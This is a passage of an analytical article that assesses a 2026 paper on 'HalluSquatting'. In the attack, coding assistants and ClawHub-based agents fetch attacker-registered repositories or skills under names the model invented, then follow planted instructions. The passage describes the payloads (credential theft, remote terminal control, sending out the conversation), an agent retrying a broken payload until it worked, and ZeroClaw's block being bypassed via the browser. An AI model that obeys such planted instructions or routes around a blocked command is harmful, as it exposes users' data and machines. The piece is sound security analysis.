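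Spira and colleagues conclude that the application is "the critical variable". The comparison between Gemini CLI and Cursor CLI doesn't establish that, because the two assistants ran different generations of Gemini. Sonnet's result also shows that a good assistant can do badly with the wrong model. A smaller test, which compared two versions of Cursor CLI running the same model, is better evidence for their conclusion.

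### How the wording of a request changed the result

Because people ask for software in different ways, the researchers tried nine wordings of the request in Cursor CLI with Gemini 3 Flash, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They used all nine on the sixteenth project, which they later used for the full attack, and four of the nine on four other recent projects. Of the 1,500 runs, 1,381 produced a usable name.

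| | Right name | Wrong name | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a web search | 877 (93.4%) | 62 (6.6%) | 939 |
| Without a search | 4 (0.9%) | 438 (99.1%) | 442 |

The models chose when to search, so this is not a controlled experiment on searching. But a gap this large is hard to explain another way, especially since models without a search tool had failed on recent projects at nearly the same rate. Cursor CLI skipped the search in about a third of the usable runs, and those runs produced seven-eighths of the wrong names.

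Searching did not always help, because one of the projects shares its name with another and a search did not settle which one the user meant. Even when Gemini 3 Flash searched every time for this project, it got the name wrong in 55% of usable runs after a plain order. This project probably accounts for most of the 62 errors that followed a search.

The wording mattered because it affected whether the model searched, and the effect varied by model. The next table gives the results for the sixteenth project. Each pair of figures comes from about 20 runs.

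| How the user asked | Gemini 3 Flash | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain order to download the project | Searched 94%, wrong 6% | Searched 0%, wrong 100% | Searched 94%, wrong 6% |
| A statement that the user needs the project | Searched 79%, wrong 26% | Searched 45%, wrong 65% | Searched 100%, wrong 0% |
| A question about the download command | Searched 100%, wrong 0% | Searched 100%, wrong 0% | Searched 100%, wrong 5% |
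| A request to write out the command | Searched 10%, wrong 90% | Searched 80%, wrong 20% | Searched 0%, wrong 100% |

When the user directly ordered a download, Gemini and GPT looked the project up first, while Sonnet downloaded it right away. When the user asked for a written command instead, Sonnet usually searched and the other two usually answered from memory. Perhaps Gemini and GPT treated the order as a task to prepare for and the written command as text they could just write. That would not explain why Sonnet did the reverse, and the researchers don't explain the difference.

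The pattern was less consistent across all five projects. Gemini gave a wrong name in 12% of usable answers to plain orders and 98% of those to requests for a written command. For Sonnet, the figures were 79% and 50%, respectively. After a plain order, Sonnet searched every time for one of the five projects and hardly ever for the other four, so the project's name, or what the model already associates with it, probably also matters.

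The wording of the request therefore explains much of Sonnet's high error rate in the test of six models. The researchers used a plain order throughout, which suited Gemini and GPT but made Sonnet skip the search. If they had asked for a written command instead, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 would probably have had higher error rates than Sonnet. The plain order is still the more relevant test for this attack because it tells the assistant to fetch the project, whereas someone who asks for a written command still has to run it or have the assistant run it.

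Questions came closest to being safe for all three models, but they failed about half the time for the project with the shared name. For one question wording, the researchers list GPT-5.2 as never searching and never giving a wrong name in 20 runs. Most of those runs can't have produced a usable address, because the whole experiment contains only four right answers without a search. The 0% error rate is therefore little evidence that GPT-5.2 could answer correctly from memory.

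### The same model in an older version

An update to Cursor CLI greatly changed the results. Spira and colleagues compared a version from 23 January 2026 with one from 8 April, using Gemini 3 Flash and the sixteenth project in both. They tried three wordings, with 20 runs each.

In the January version, the model searched in only 5% to 15% of runs. It gave the registrable name in 13 to 15 of every 20 runs and no usable address in the rest. It never gave the real owner. In the April version, the model searched in 95% of runs when given a plain order, and only one of the 18 usable answers was wrong.

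This is fairly strong evidence that the assistant matters, since the researchers changed only the version. The evidence would be stronger if they had identified what Cursor did differently, because the company hosting a model can also change the model without renaming it. The improvement was also limited to some wordings. In the April version, two slightly different requests for a written command still produced wrong names in 60% and 90% of usable answers.

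Another set of runs gives some reason to doubt that these percentages are stable. The researchers asked Cursor CLI for the sixteenth project 100 times with each of seven models. Gemini 3 Flash gave the right owner in 85% of its answers, while GPT-5.2 gave the wrong, registrable one in 84%. In the phrasing experiment, both models had done well after a plain order, when they searched, and badly when asked to write out a command, when neither searched much. The 700 runs match neither of those results, and the paper's captions describe the wording of the request in two different ways. Opus 4.5, which had made no mistakes on the ten recent projects, gave the registrable name in 11% of these runs. On average across the seven models, that name made up about 51% of answers and the real one about 24%.

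### The full attack on six assistants

For the full attack, Spira and colleagues took the wrong name for the sixteenth project and registered it on GitHub. They then asked each of the six assistants for the project in 20 separate trials.

The attack worked on all six assistants. The share of all trials in which the assistant fetched the planted copy and the payload then worked ranged from 20% to 65%, depending on the assistant. In one case, an error stopped the planted script from working, and the agent fixed the error and reran the script until it succeeded. The researchers did not measure how often this happened.

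Twenty trials are enough to show that an attack is possible, but they give only a rough idea of how often it works. For the assistant where the attack succeeded in 4 of 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 8% to 42%. For the one where it succeeded in 13, the interval is about 43% to 82%. If the experiment were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals calculated this way would include the true rate. The assistants with the lowest and highest rates probably do differ, but the trials can't reliably rank the ones in between.

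These intervals allow only for chance and assume that the trials fairly represent what users would encounter. Real requests involve many projects, but the researchers used only one, the unusually favourable sixteenth project. The Gemini CLI results show how much this choice can matter. With some of the ten recent projects, an attacker could have caught many of the requests to that assistant, but with three of them it never gave a name that an attacker could have registered. If the researchers had run the full attack on one of those three, they might have reported that Gemini CLI was immune.

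### GitHub Copilot

Spira and colleagues tested Copilot Chat 0.36.2, which runs inside Microsoft's code editor VS Code, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as its model. Copilot fetched the planted repository in 7 of the 20 trials and ran the payload in all seven, so the attack's overall success rate was 35%.

The 95% interval for the overall rate is roughly 18% to 57%, so Copilot could be nearly as vulnerable as the worst of the six assistants or about as resistant as the best. Seven successes out of seven are compatible with a true run rate as low as about 65%.

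In 13 of 20 trials, Copilot avoided the attack because it never downloaded the attacker's files. In the other seven, it downloaded them and the payload ran. Users of this version were protected mainly by the chance that Copilot would not give the wrong name the attacker was using.

It's hard to say why Copilot gave that name in about a third of trials. The researchers did not include GPT-4.1 among the six models they tested without an assistant, or among the seven they tried on this project in Cursor CLI. Without a figure for the model alone, there is no way to tell how much Copilot itself reduced the risk.

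The combination of Copilot and GPT-4.1 was ordinary, since GitHub (2025) had made GPT-4.1 the default model for Copilot Chat and its agent mode in May 2025. The model was getting old by early 2026, and the researchers used OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 elsewhere in the paper. The version of Copilot, 0.36, was more recent. Microsoft's changelog, *GitHub Copilot Chat in VS Code*, dates it to 8 January 2026.

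### Follow-up questions and approval prompts

The attack's success rate on Copilot depends on the user asking the harmless follow-up question, whereas the attack sometimes worked on Gemini CLI and Cline without it. Even on the same assistant, the attack could need one request in one trial and two in the next.

It is natural to ask how to run a program after downloading it, so the need for this follow-up question does little to hinder the attack. But some people will open the files themselves, or download a project and forget about it. The 35% applies only to users who ask, so the share of all Copilot users who would have been hijacked after downloading the wrong copy would be somewhat lower.

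Approval settings matter more. The Hacker News reports that these assistants ask before running a command by default, and that the danger lies in automatic modes that let users turn off these prompts. But according to Spira and colleagues, Cline's default settings approved Python commands automatically, and one of their payloads was a Python script. A Cline user could therefore lose credentials after a single request, without having changed any settings or approved the script.

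Copilot's defaults were stricter. Version 0.36 added several commands to the list that Copilot could run without asking, and Microsoft's examples are mostly tools for listing files and searching or editing text. The examples don't include downloading a repository or running a Python script, so a user with default settings would probably have had to approve both. If so, the 35% success rate applies to users who approve whatever Copilot proposes, and a more cautious user might have stopped some of the seven successful attacks.

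It is unclear how many users would be that suspicious, since they believe they have the real project. Some may no longer see the approval prompts, because version 0.35, released in December 2025, let Copilot users approve all terminal commands for the rest of a session at once. The researchers did not test how real users respond to these prompts, so their results don't show how much protection the prompts provide.

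### Where the planted instructions were

The paper contradicts itself on whether the hostile instructions were ever in the public repository, which also affects what the trials measured. The researchers probably worked in two stages, adding the instructions to the downloaded files on their own machine. If so, each success combines two results and was not one uninterrupted attack.

For Copilot, it hardly matters whether the text came from GitHub or from an edit on the test machine, because there was a pause between the download and the follow-up question, and the assistant would have read the same text either way. A local edit is harder to reconcile with the report that Gemini CLI and Cline could go from the user's request to a working payload in a single turn. The researchers would have had to replace the files while the assistant was still working, or start again with the altered files already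 in place. Either method could show that the assistant follows the instructions, but wouldn't be quite the same as the attack a victim would experience.

The two-stage method also gave GitHub no chance to detect the hostile files. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that attackers can evade such scanning fairly easily.

### Later versions

The Copilot setup that the researchers tested was no longer available when the paper came out on 8 July 2026. GitHub had removed GPT-4.1 from all of Copilot on 1 June and suggested GPT-5.5 as a replacement (GitHub, *GPT-4.1 deprecated*, 2026). In March, it had introduced GPT-5.3-Codex as Copilot's newest base model (GitHub, 2026).

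The program around the model had also changed. Version 0.37, released on 4 February, included an experimental sandbox that restricts terminal commands on Mac and Linux to the project's folder and trusted websites. If the user had turned it on, the sandbox would have hindered one of the payloads in the July paper, which searched the whole disk for credentials and sent them to an outside server.

Other changes gave Copilot more freedom. In March, Microsoft added permission levels that users can set for each session. GitHub (2026) lists them as Default, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot. On Autopilot, which GitHub released as a public preview, the agent approves its own actions, retries after errors and continues until it has finished the task. A user who chose this setting would lose the chance to refuse a suspicious command.

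These changes could have raised or lowered Copilot's rate, and a newer model might search more or less often. The Cursor CLI results show that an update within a few months can make a nearly certain error rare, but that the improvement may disappear when the user asks in a different way. The 35% figure is a reasonable estimate for one setup in early 2026, but it doesn't reliably indicate Copilot's rate at the end of the year.

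There seems to be no published retest of the attack on a later version of Copilot or any of the other five assistants. Two studies from the summer of 2026 address parts of the same problem. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) examines how a user's request affects whether coding agents run malicious code hidden in a repository. The researchers place a secret on an isolated test system and count an attack as successful only if the secret reaches their server. They also have another language model read the record of each run to check whether the agent warned the user. This measures the run step more carefully than the July paper does, but the agent already has the malicious repository when each test begins, so the results can't show how often an assistant would have fetched the wrong one.

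*Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) is closer to the fetch step and covers Anthropic's Claude Code, which Spira and colleagues did not test. The researchers found a skill name that Claude Code repeatedly invented in response to a particular request. They published a harmless skill under that name on GitHub and made the request again in an isolated environment, and Claude Code recommended the skill. This was a single demonstration, and it showed a recommendation, not an installation. It does suggest that invented names are a problem for coding assistants beyond the six in the July paper.

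## How often did it work on OpenClaw and its relatives?

OpenClaw and its relatives got names wrong more often than most of the coding assistants, and they nearly always made the same mistake. Spira and colleagues tested 14 skills on OpenClaw. In about nine of every ten trials, it chose a name that an outsider could register. The full attack's overall success rate was 80% to 100% with Claude models. But the researchers picked skills whose names tend to cause errors, so the rate for a typical skill is probably much lower.

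### From a title to an install name

Each skill on ClawHub has a title, which people see on the website, and an install name, a short identifier that the marketplace uses to find the skill. Several skills can share a title, but at the time of the tests no two had the same install name. A skill's install name doesn't have to resemble its title.

Users normally ask for a skill in plain words, and the language model turns the request into an install command. To do this, it uses a guidance file that ClawHub publishes and the assistant loads for every installation. In May 2026, the command needed only the install name, according to OpenClaw's *CLI*, a reference page for ClawHub's commands. The model therefore didn't have to know who had published the skill, a detail that coding assistants often got wrong on GitHub.

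Sometimes the model writes an install name and the assistant requests it straight away. If the model is unsure, the assistant searches ClawHub and installs the top result. It could also show the user a list and ask which skill they meant, but the researchers never saw it do this.

They describe two ways the conversion goes wrong. In the first, the assistant drops a word. Suppose Dana asks for an imaginary skill called Gadget Tidewatch, whose install name contains both words. The assistant treats "gadget" as filler and requests a skill called "tidewatch". If no such skill exists, an attacker can publish one.

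In the second, the title and the install name differ. Suppose the publisher of a skill titled Harbour Planner had registered it under an abbreviation of the company's name. The model couldn't infer that abbreviation from the title, so it would make up an install name from the words Dana gave it. Even if she copied the title exactly from ClawHub's page, her assistant would ask for the wrong skill.

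A search can sometimes correct this second error, but it did not help with three skills whose documentation was in Chinese. When the researchers searched for the skills' English titles, the real skills did not appear in the first ten results.

Registering an unclaimed name was easy. Andrew Nesbitt, who helped to name slopsquatting, writes in *skills registry threat models* (2026) that marketplaces that assign their own names mostly give them to whoever asks first, without checking whether a new name is close to an existing one. He adds that these marketplaces are often searched by AI agents rather than people. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026) reports that attackers were already publishing on ClawHub, which required only a GitHub account at least a week old.

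OpenClaw can install from ClawHub as soon as the user sets it up. Users of ZeroClaw and NanoClaw first have to add ClawHub's program, so fewer of them are exposed.

### One popular skill, four models

In the first experiment, Spira and colleagues asked OpenClaw for the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub, which had about 212,000 installs. They ran OpenClaw with four language models, making ten attempts with each. A person ran every trial by hand, which is why there were so few. Each trial began with a fresh copy of OpenClaw, with default settings and no memory of earlier conversations.

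OpenClaw did not install the right skill in any of the 40 trials. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4, it chose the same name all 30 times, and an attacker could have registered that name. With Claude Opus 4.6, it chose that name eight times and someone else's existing skill twice. An attacker who had registered the name would have received 38 of the 40 requests.

For this skill, models from two companies gave the same name in response to 95% of requests. The models' answers overlapped far less for repositories, where even the most widely shared invented names came mostly from two GPT models.

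However, this result covers only one skill, and it can't hold for everyone who installs that skill, which could hardly have reached 212,000 installs if assistants always got its name wrong. Some people probably typed the install name themselves, and others may have used different models or earlier versions of OpenClaw. The researchers don't discuss this.

### Fourteen skills

In the second experiment, the researchers used one model, Sonnet 4.6, and varied the skill. They chose seven skills for each type of error and asked OpenClaw for each skill by title ten times. OpenClaw picked a registrable name in 127 of the 140 trials (90.7%) and the correct name in the other 13.

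| Trials out of ten with a registrable name | Skills chosen for a dropped word | Skills chosen for a differing title |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 9 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All trials | 60 of 70 | 67 of 70 |

Most skills failed every time or nearly every time. For the skill that failed only twice, OpenClaw usually kept the word the researchers expected it to drop. For the one that failed seven times, it sometimes searched ClawHub and found the real skill.

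The researchers selected the 14 skills because they fitted one of the two patterns, so most of them could be expected to install incorrectly, and the 90.7% is not the rate for a typical skill. The researchers had begun with the ten most-installed skills and found that OpenClaw dropped a word from the first one they tried. They then noticed the problem with titles while looking through more of the catalogue.

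The rate for ordinary requests depends on how many of ClawHub's 56,000 skills have such names and how often people ask for them. The paper doesn't give either figure or report results for the other nine skills in the top ten. For example, if one request in ten were for a skill with a troublesome name, and OpenClaw handled all the others perfectly, the overall rate would be about 9%.

It is also unclear what was on the marketplace during these trials. The researchers counted a name as registrable if nobody held it, but they write in the ethics section that they had registered these names themselves and filled them with copies of the real skills. The search results in the paper's appendix include some of those copies. If the copies were already there during the trials, an assistant that searched could have found and installed one even if it would not have made up the name. A real attacker would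 also have published a skill before anyone asked for it, so the figures may still be a fair guide to the danger, but they are a less reliable measure of how often the model invents a name.

### Three assistants

The third experiment compared OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, all running Sonnet 4.6. The researchers used three of the 14 skills: the popular one from the first experiment, one with English documentation and a differing title, and one with Chinese documentation. They asked each assistant for each skill ten times.

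The assistants chose a registrable name in 85 of the 90 trials (94.4%). OpenClaw did so in 27 of 30, ZeroClaw in 28 and NanoClaw in all 30. All five correct answers were for the skill with English documentation.

OpenClaw's three results are identical to its results for the same skills in the second experiment, so the researchers may have counted the same trials twice. Without OpenClaw's results, the new evidence is 58 registrable names in 60 trials on ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, which still leaves little doubt that the problem extends beyond OpenClaw.

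The three programs used the same model and marketplace, and ZeroClaw and NanoClaw handle skills the way OpenClaw does, so the results do not show that they went wrong independently. Spira and colleagues call skill squatting "universal" across assistants compatible with ClawHub, but they tested three of them, with one model, on skills they already expected to fail. All the evidence that the error carries over to other models comes from the popular skill.

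### Testing ClawHub's guidance file

For the popular skill, the word the models dropped was a generic one that appears throughout ClawHub's guidance file, including in the headings and sample commands. The researchers suspected that the models treated it as standard wording and so removed it from the user's request. skills.sh's *clawhub* (2026) reproduces a guidance file distributed with OpenClaw, probably the one the researchers used or a similar one. The file consists mostly of sample commands, and those for installing, updating and publishing a skill use the same placeholder name, which contains the generic word.

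To test their explanation, Spira and colleagues asked six chat models directly, without OpenClaw, which command an AI assistant should run to install the popular skill. They attached the guidance file, then repeated the question with an edited file that replaced the generic word with other words. The table shows how many of each model's ten answers contained the shortened, registrable name.

| Model | Original file | Edited file |
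|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 10 |
| ChatGPT-5.4 Instant | 7 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-5.4 Thinking | 10 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Fast | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 7 | 0 |
| All models | 48 of 60 (80%) | 17 of 60 (28%) |

Editing one text file removed nearly two-thirds of the errors, without any change to the models. Opus made ten of the 17 errors that remained. The other five models gave the shortened name in 7 of 50 answers, down from 38. The researchers suggest that Opus drops the word because of its training or the way it reasons, in which case a better guidance file would not help.

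The wording of the request mattered too, as it had with repositories. When the researchers simply asked for a command to install the skill and attached the original file, both Gemini models dropped the word in every answer, but the Claude and ChatGPT models never did. Without a guidance file, none of the six dropped it. Gemini 3 Thinking found the real skill every time by searching the web, but the other five made different mistakes, such as pointing to made-up GitHub addresses or to packages outside ClawHub.

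These results support the researchers' explanation but don't isolate the cause. The edited file differed from the original in more than one word. The researchers also never asked the question in the table without a file, so it isn't certain that the models would have kept the word without one. And they tested only one skill and one type of error. Nobody has run a similar experiment on skills whose title and install name differ, but those errors fairly clearly happen because the model doesn't have the information it needs.

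### The full attack

The researchers measured the two halves of the attack separately. They first counted how often an assistant fetched their harmless copy from the ClawHub marketplace. Then they installed a harmful version on their own test machine, asked the assistant to use it, and counted how often the payload worked. They never published the harmful version on ClawHub.

One payload misused the assistant's built-in tools to send the conversation to the researchers' server. The other, for remote code execution, was a script that gave another computer control of the terminal. It was hidden in an ordinary-looking file. The overall rates in the table combine the two halves.

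| Assistant and model | Fetched the copy | Overall rate, misuse of tools | Overall rate, remote code execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% |
| OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 80% |
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 Codex | 10 of 10 | 100% | 40% |
| ZeroClaw with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% |
| NanoClaw with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% |

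With Opus, OpenClaw fetched the copy in eight of ten trials, and each payload worked in ten of ten separate trials. The resulting 80% is a reasonable estimate of how often the complete attack would succeed, but the researchers did not measure that rate directly. The harmful skill also did not have to get past ClawHub's screening.

The fetch rates match the earlier results for the popular skill exactly, so the researchers probably used that skill here or reused those trials. The overall rates depend heavily on which skill is used. With the skill that produced a registrable name in only two of ten trials, the overall rate on OpenClaw with Sonnet would have been about 20% even if the payload had worked every time.

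GPT-5.4 Codex was the only model that fully inspected the skill's scripts before running them, and it sometimes refused. The remote-control payload worked in four of GPT's ten trials and in all 40 trials with Claude models. The 95% confidence interval for GPT's rate is about 17% to 69%, while the interval for a result of ten out of ten is about 72% to 100%. The difference between GPT and the Claude models is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain because there were so few trials.

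Inspection did not protect against the other payload, which worked with GPT every time. It consisted of instructions for the assistant's own tools, so the model may have had no suspicious script to find. A user whose assistant refused to give an attacker control of the terminal could still have lost the whole conversation.

Once the harmful version was on the machine, it worked in 94 of 100 trials across both payloads. With the planted repositories, the payload worked in 55 of the 89 cases in which a coding assistant had fetched the wrong one. The models were different, so this isn't a clean comparison, but there is good reason to expect a gap. A coding assistant reads a project's documentation as background material, whereas a skill is meant to tell the assistant what to do. Nesbitt explains in *skills registry threat models* that an active skill's text joins the system prompt, the standing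 instructions a model receives along with the user's messages. The skill can also use any permission the user has already given the assistant.

The stricter designs of ZeroClaw and NanoClaw gave only limited protection. ZeroClaw blocked the command meant to send out the conversation, but the assistant then sent the conversation and its stored memories through the user's web browser. NanoClaw runs its agents in a container, which separates them from the rest of the computer. Remote code execution there gave the researchers control of the container and everything the agent could reach inside it, but not of the host machine, according to NanoClaw's developers. The 100% for NanoClaw therefore describes a less serious result than the 100% for OpenClaw.

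### Easier to repair than the repository errors

The repository errors come mainly from gaps in the models' training, which recur with each new project. Much of the trouble with skills comes from the software around the model. ClawHub gave each skill two names that might not match, its guidance file encouraged models to drop a word, and its install command accepted any name the model produced. The developers of ClawHub and OpenClaw can change all of this without retraining a model, and one fix could help every assistant that installs from the marketplace.

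The same arrangement explains why the errors were so uniform. Different models guess different owners for a repository, but assistants that read the same guidance file and start from the same title have much less to guess. This shared fault makes the attacker's work easier for as long as it lasts.

OpenClaw has since changed how it installs skills. The version in the tests, 2026.3.23-2, dates from March. In May, OpenClaw's own install command still accepted an install name alone, as its *Skills* documentation shows. The release notes for version 2026.8.1 describe ClawHub installs that keep track of the chosen publisher and security scan results. By October, the standard command named both the owner and the skill. According to OpenClaw's *Skills CLI*, the program now checks most community skills before downloading them and blocks any that ClawHub has marked as malicious. The install command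 in ClawHub's separate command-line program had changed in the same way by November, and that program can limit a search to exact install names, according to the newer edition of OpenClaw's *CLI*.

Nothing in the documentation links these changes to the July paper, and there seems to be no published retest. The standard install command now needs an owner as well as an install name, which should help if it makes assistants look a skill up before installing it. If the model guesses the owner instead, ClawHub will have the same problem as GitHub. Different publishers can also now use the same install name, according to OpenClaw's *HTTP API* documentation, so an assistant could get that name right and still fetch a stranger's skill. Even an exact search will find a planted skill if someone has already registered the name that the model invented.

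## Could this build a large botnet, and has anyone done so?

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have publicly confirmed a HalluSquatting attack by a criminal. The method could in principle put bots on many computers, but the researchers didn't collect the figures needed to estimate how many. The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from people who registered wrong names and counted the downloads. A few of those names got thousands of downloads a week, while others got almost none.

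### One planted copy, many machines

Spira and colleagues argue that HalluSquatting amplifies an attack, because one planted repository or skill can catch many of the requests for a popular project. Their argument amounts to a multiplication:

hijacked machines = requests per day × days online × fetch rate × run rate

Only requests in which someone asks an AI agent for the project by its short name count. "Days online" is how long the planted resource stays up. The fetch rate is the share of requests in which the tool downloads the planted copy, and the run rate is the share of those downloads in which the payload works.

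The most persuasive part of the argument is that two of these factors tend to be high together, because the newest projects can attract many requests and are also the ones models most often get wrong.

The researchers suggest the machines could be used for ransomware, mining cryptocurrency or flooding websites with traffic. Knocking a large website offline can take many thousands of bots, but a ransomware gang can profit from a handful of computers in the right companies. Programmers' computers also tend to hold passwords and access keys for their employers' systems, so a botnet of a few hundred of them, though small by historical standards, could still do a lot of damage.

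### How Mirai grew

The researchers cite Mirai as an example of a botnet that floods websites. Antonakakis, April and colleagues traced its growth in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (USENIX Security, 2017). An infected camera or router contacted random internet addresses and tried a short list of default passwords. When a device accepted one, Mirai's operators infected it too, and it joined the search. Mirai took over about 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and peaked at about 600,000.

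Every device that Mirai captured helped it find more, but hijacking Dana's computer through HalluSquatting doesn't make anyone else more likely to ask for Quillbarrow. The number of new bots each day therefore depends on the number of requests, not on how many bots the attacker already has. The botnet would grow while the project was popular and then level off. To keep it growing, the attacker would have to plant copies of other projects.

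HalluSquatting has some advantages over Mirai's method. The Hacker News points out that it needs no weak passwords and no worm, and that the hostile instructions arrive as text, which firewalls don't scan for. Mirai depended on particular kinds of poorly secured device, whereas AI agents run on all the common operating systems, so a manufacturer can't remove the whole botnet by fixing one product.

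These advantages mostly help an attacker get into the computers. The attacker would still need a bot that works on each of those operating systems. The bot would also have to contact its operator over the network, where a company's security staff can look for it as they do for other malware. People pay more attention to their work computers than to their cameras, so some would probably notice the bot sooner.

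### What the researchers didn't measure

The laboratory tests measured the fetch rate and the run rate, mostly using names that favoured the attacker. The other two factors in the multiplication are unknown.

Nobody has published how many people ask an AI agent for a project by its short name. The researchers infer high demand from lists of trending projects and skills, but popularity on those lists is a poor measure of such requests. GitHub users can star a project without downloading it. Anyone who finds a project on GitHub can also see its full address, and an assistant given that address doesn't have to guess. The people at risk are those who heard the name elsewhere, perhaps from a colleague or in a video, and nobody knows what share of users they are.

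ClawHub's install counts have a different weakness. They cover only installs of the real skill, so they omit the people the attacker would have caught, whose assistants asked for something else.

How long a planted resource would stay online is also unknown, because the researchers published only harmless copies. A copy that works like the real software could go unnoticed for some time. But each new victim might notice something odd and report it, so a very successful copy might not last as long as an obscure one. An update to a popular assistant could also stop new victims from reaching the copy while it was still online, as the change in Cursor CLI suggests.

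Strangers could download those copies, so the researchers came close to measuring the demand directly. Their paper doesn't report how many people downloaded them, in the ethics section or the appendices. The team could probably have found out, because ClawHub displays install counts and GitHub shows a repository's owner how often it has recently been cloned. Keeping the GitHub repository private between experiments would have lowered its count, but even a rough figure would have been better evidence of a possible botnet's size than any of the hijacking tests.

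The fetch rate also varied so much between setups that an average for real users would have to weight each tool by its number of users, which the researchers don't do.

The researchers nevertheless describe their findings as probably "a lower bound on the real-world exposure". They expect other tools and sites to be vulnerable too, and attackers to write better payloads than theirs. Both are plausible. But the number of requests is unknown, so a minimum success rate doesn't give a minimum number of victims, and the researchers ran the full attack on coding assistants with an unusually easy target. Their results could be too low for some tools and too high for typical projects.

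### Downloads of names that shouldn't exist

Several people have registered wrong names for software packages and waited to see who would request them. These experiments show how much demand a wrong name can attract, though they tested packages rather than repositories or skills.

The earliest result, also one of the largest, came from Bar Lanyado, who had documented invented package names in 2023. He asked several models 2,500 programming questions, noted which invented names came up repeatedly, and published a harmless package under one of them. It had 30,000 downloads in three months, as Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. Some of those downloads may have come from people following Alibaba's instructions rather than an AI's advice. Alibaba had copied the wrong command into the documentation of one of its own projects, according to Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků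 nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*.

Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security ran a larger experiment on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. While following a project's documentation, he had found a command to run a package that didn't exist. He searched npm for similar mistakes, registered 14 of the missing names in July 2025 and had 128 by January 2026. The packages received 121,539 downloads in seven months, with a peak of 4,236 in one day, Eriksen reports in *npx Confusion*.

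Three names accounted for 79% of the downloads. Several others received no more than security scanners and mirror sites would explain, since these automatically download every new release 60 to 100 times. The number of projects that mentioned a name was a poor predictor of its downloads. An attacker who registered one of the top three names would have received a large number of downloads, but most of the other names would have brought in very few.

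Eriksen writes that the peak could have meant about 4,000 compromised machines a week. That is too high as a count of machines because, as he acknowledges elsewhere, a company's build server may download the same package many times. Still, downloads fell over the Christmas holidays, which suggests that people at work caused many of them. His experiment shows that wrong names can attract heavy traffic, but it isn't evidence about AI, because he took the names from documentation and scripts and couldn't tell how many downloads came from agents.

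Eriksen's other experiment, on the made-up package name that had spread to 237 code projects, is closer to HalluSquatting. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traces the name to a single update in October 2025, when somebody added 47 AI-written skills to a public repository, apparently without checking them. A model seems to have merged the names of two real packages. About 100 of the 237 projects were direct copies of that repository, one user had pasted the skill containing the name into more than 30 of their own projects, and someone had translated it into Japanese.

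Eriksen registered the name on 14 January 2026 and published an empty package. It had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal scanner activity. On the following days it had 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3. He attributes these later downloads to AI agents following the skill's instructions, because requests for an unwanted package normally stop after the first day. The explanation is reasonable, though he doesn't identify the agents.

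That makes 12 downloads in five days for a name that appeared in 237 projects. If an attacker had owned the name, and every download had come from a different computer, the attack would have had 12 victims. None of the 237 was a major project, so a name that agents invent for something very popular might be downloaded much more. The number 237, which most accounts of this case emphasise, measures how often people copied a file and is weak evidence of how many agents acted on it.

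The August 2026 study of websites' files for AI agents is the clearest evidence that agents inside companies will fetch and run a stranger's package. Pandex, the company that ran the study, received the first signal from one of its packages four minutes after publication, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*. A quick signal can also come from a security scanner running a new package, but the researchers' analysis showed that Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes agent had taken part in installations, according to Xakep's *Ошибки в llms.txt вынуждают Claude, Codex и Hermes запускать чужой код* (2026).

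Pandex also tested how readily different models would run such a package when given a one-line request to build something with a vendor's software, using the vendor's documentation. Two of OpenAI's GPT-5 models ran the planted package at least 90% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 ran it about 30% of the time on a medium effort setting. Tom's Hardware adds that the more autonomous recent models were generally easier to trick than their predecessors. For HalluSquatting, this suggests that newer models won't necessarily be more careful, even if they know more names.

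The signals in this study came from real companies, but there were only a few dozen. The researchers registered only some of the names they had found, so they could probably have received more signals. The agents read the wrong name in a company's own documentation, so they didn't have to invent one. The total number of faulty references is either 227 or 237, depending on the published account.

In another study, Glow Labs, a group of security researchers, examined records of real coding sessions in which nobody had planted anything but an agent had installed or suggested an abandoned MCP server, a program that connects AI agents to other services. The agent appeared to have supplied the outdated name from memory in 98% of those sessions, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026). In the other 2%, the user had asked for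 the server by name.

HalluSquatting depends on this habit, and Glow Labs found it in everyday work with tools from several companies. Glow Labs looked only at sessions that had gone wrong in this way, so the 98% isn't the rate for coding sessions in general. The packages also existed. They were downloaded more than 17.3 million times between July 2025 and the time of the study, but nobody has separated downloads by agents from those by people and older automatic setups.

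### Criminals at invented addresses

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has reported that criminals are already exploiting web addresses invented by language models. Its *Phantom Squatting*, published a week before the HalluSquatting paper, describes asking two small language models 685,339 questions about 913 well-known brands. The models produced 2.1 million web addresses, about 37% of which led nowhere. From those, the researchers identified roughly 250,000 unregistered domains. A domain is the part of a web address that a person or company can buy.

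The 250,000 figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the article. Unit 42 attributes only about 87,600 of the dead addresses to nonexistent domains. The others were made-up pages or subdomains of existing domains, which nobody can register. The researchers may have misclassified some addresses, for instance those where both the domain and the subdomain were invented. They also wrote their questions to provoke mistakes, so the total doesn't indicate how often ordinary users receive a made-up address.

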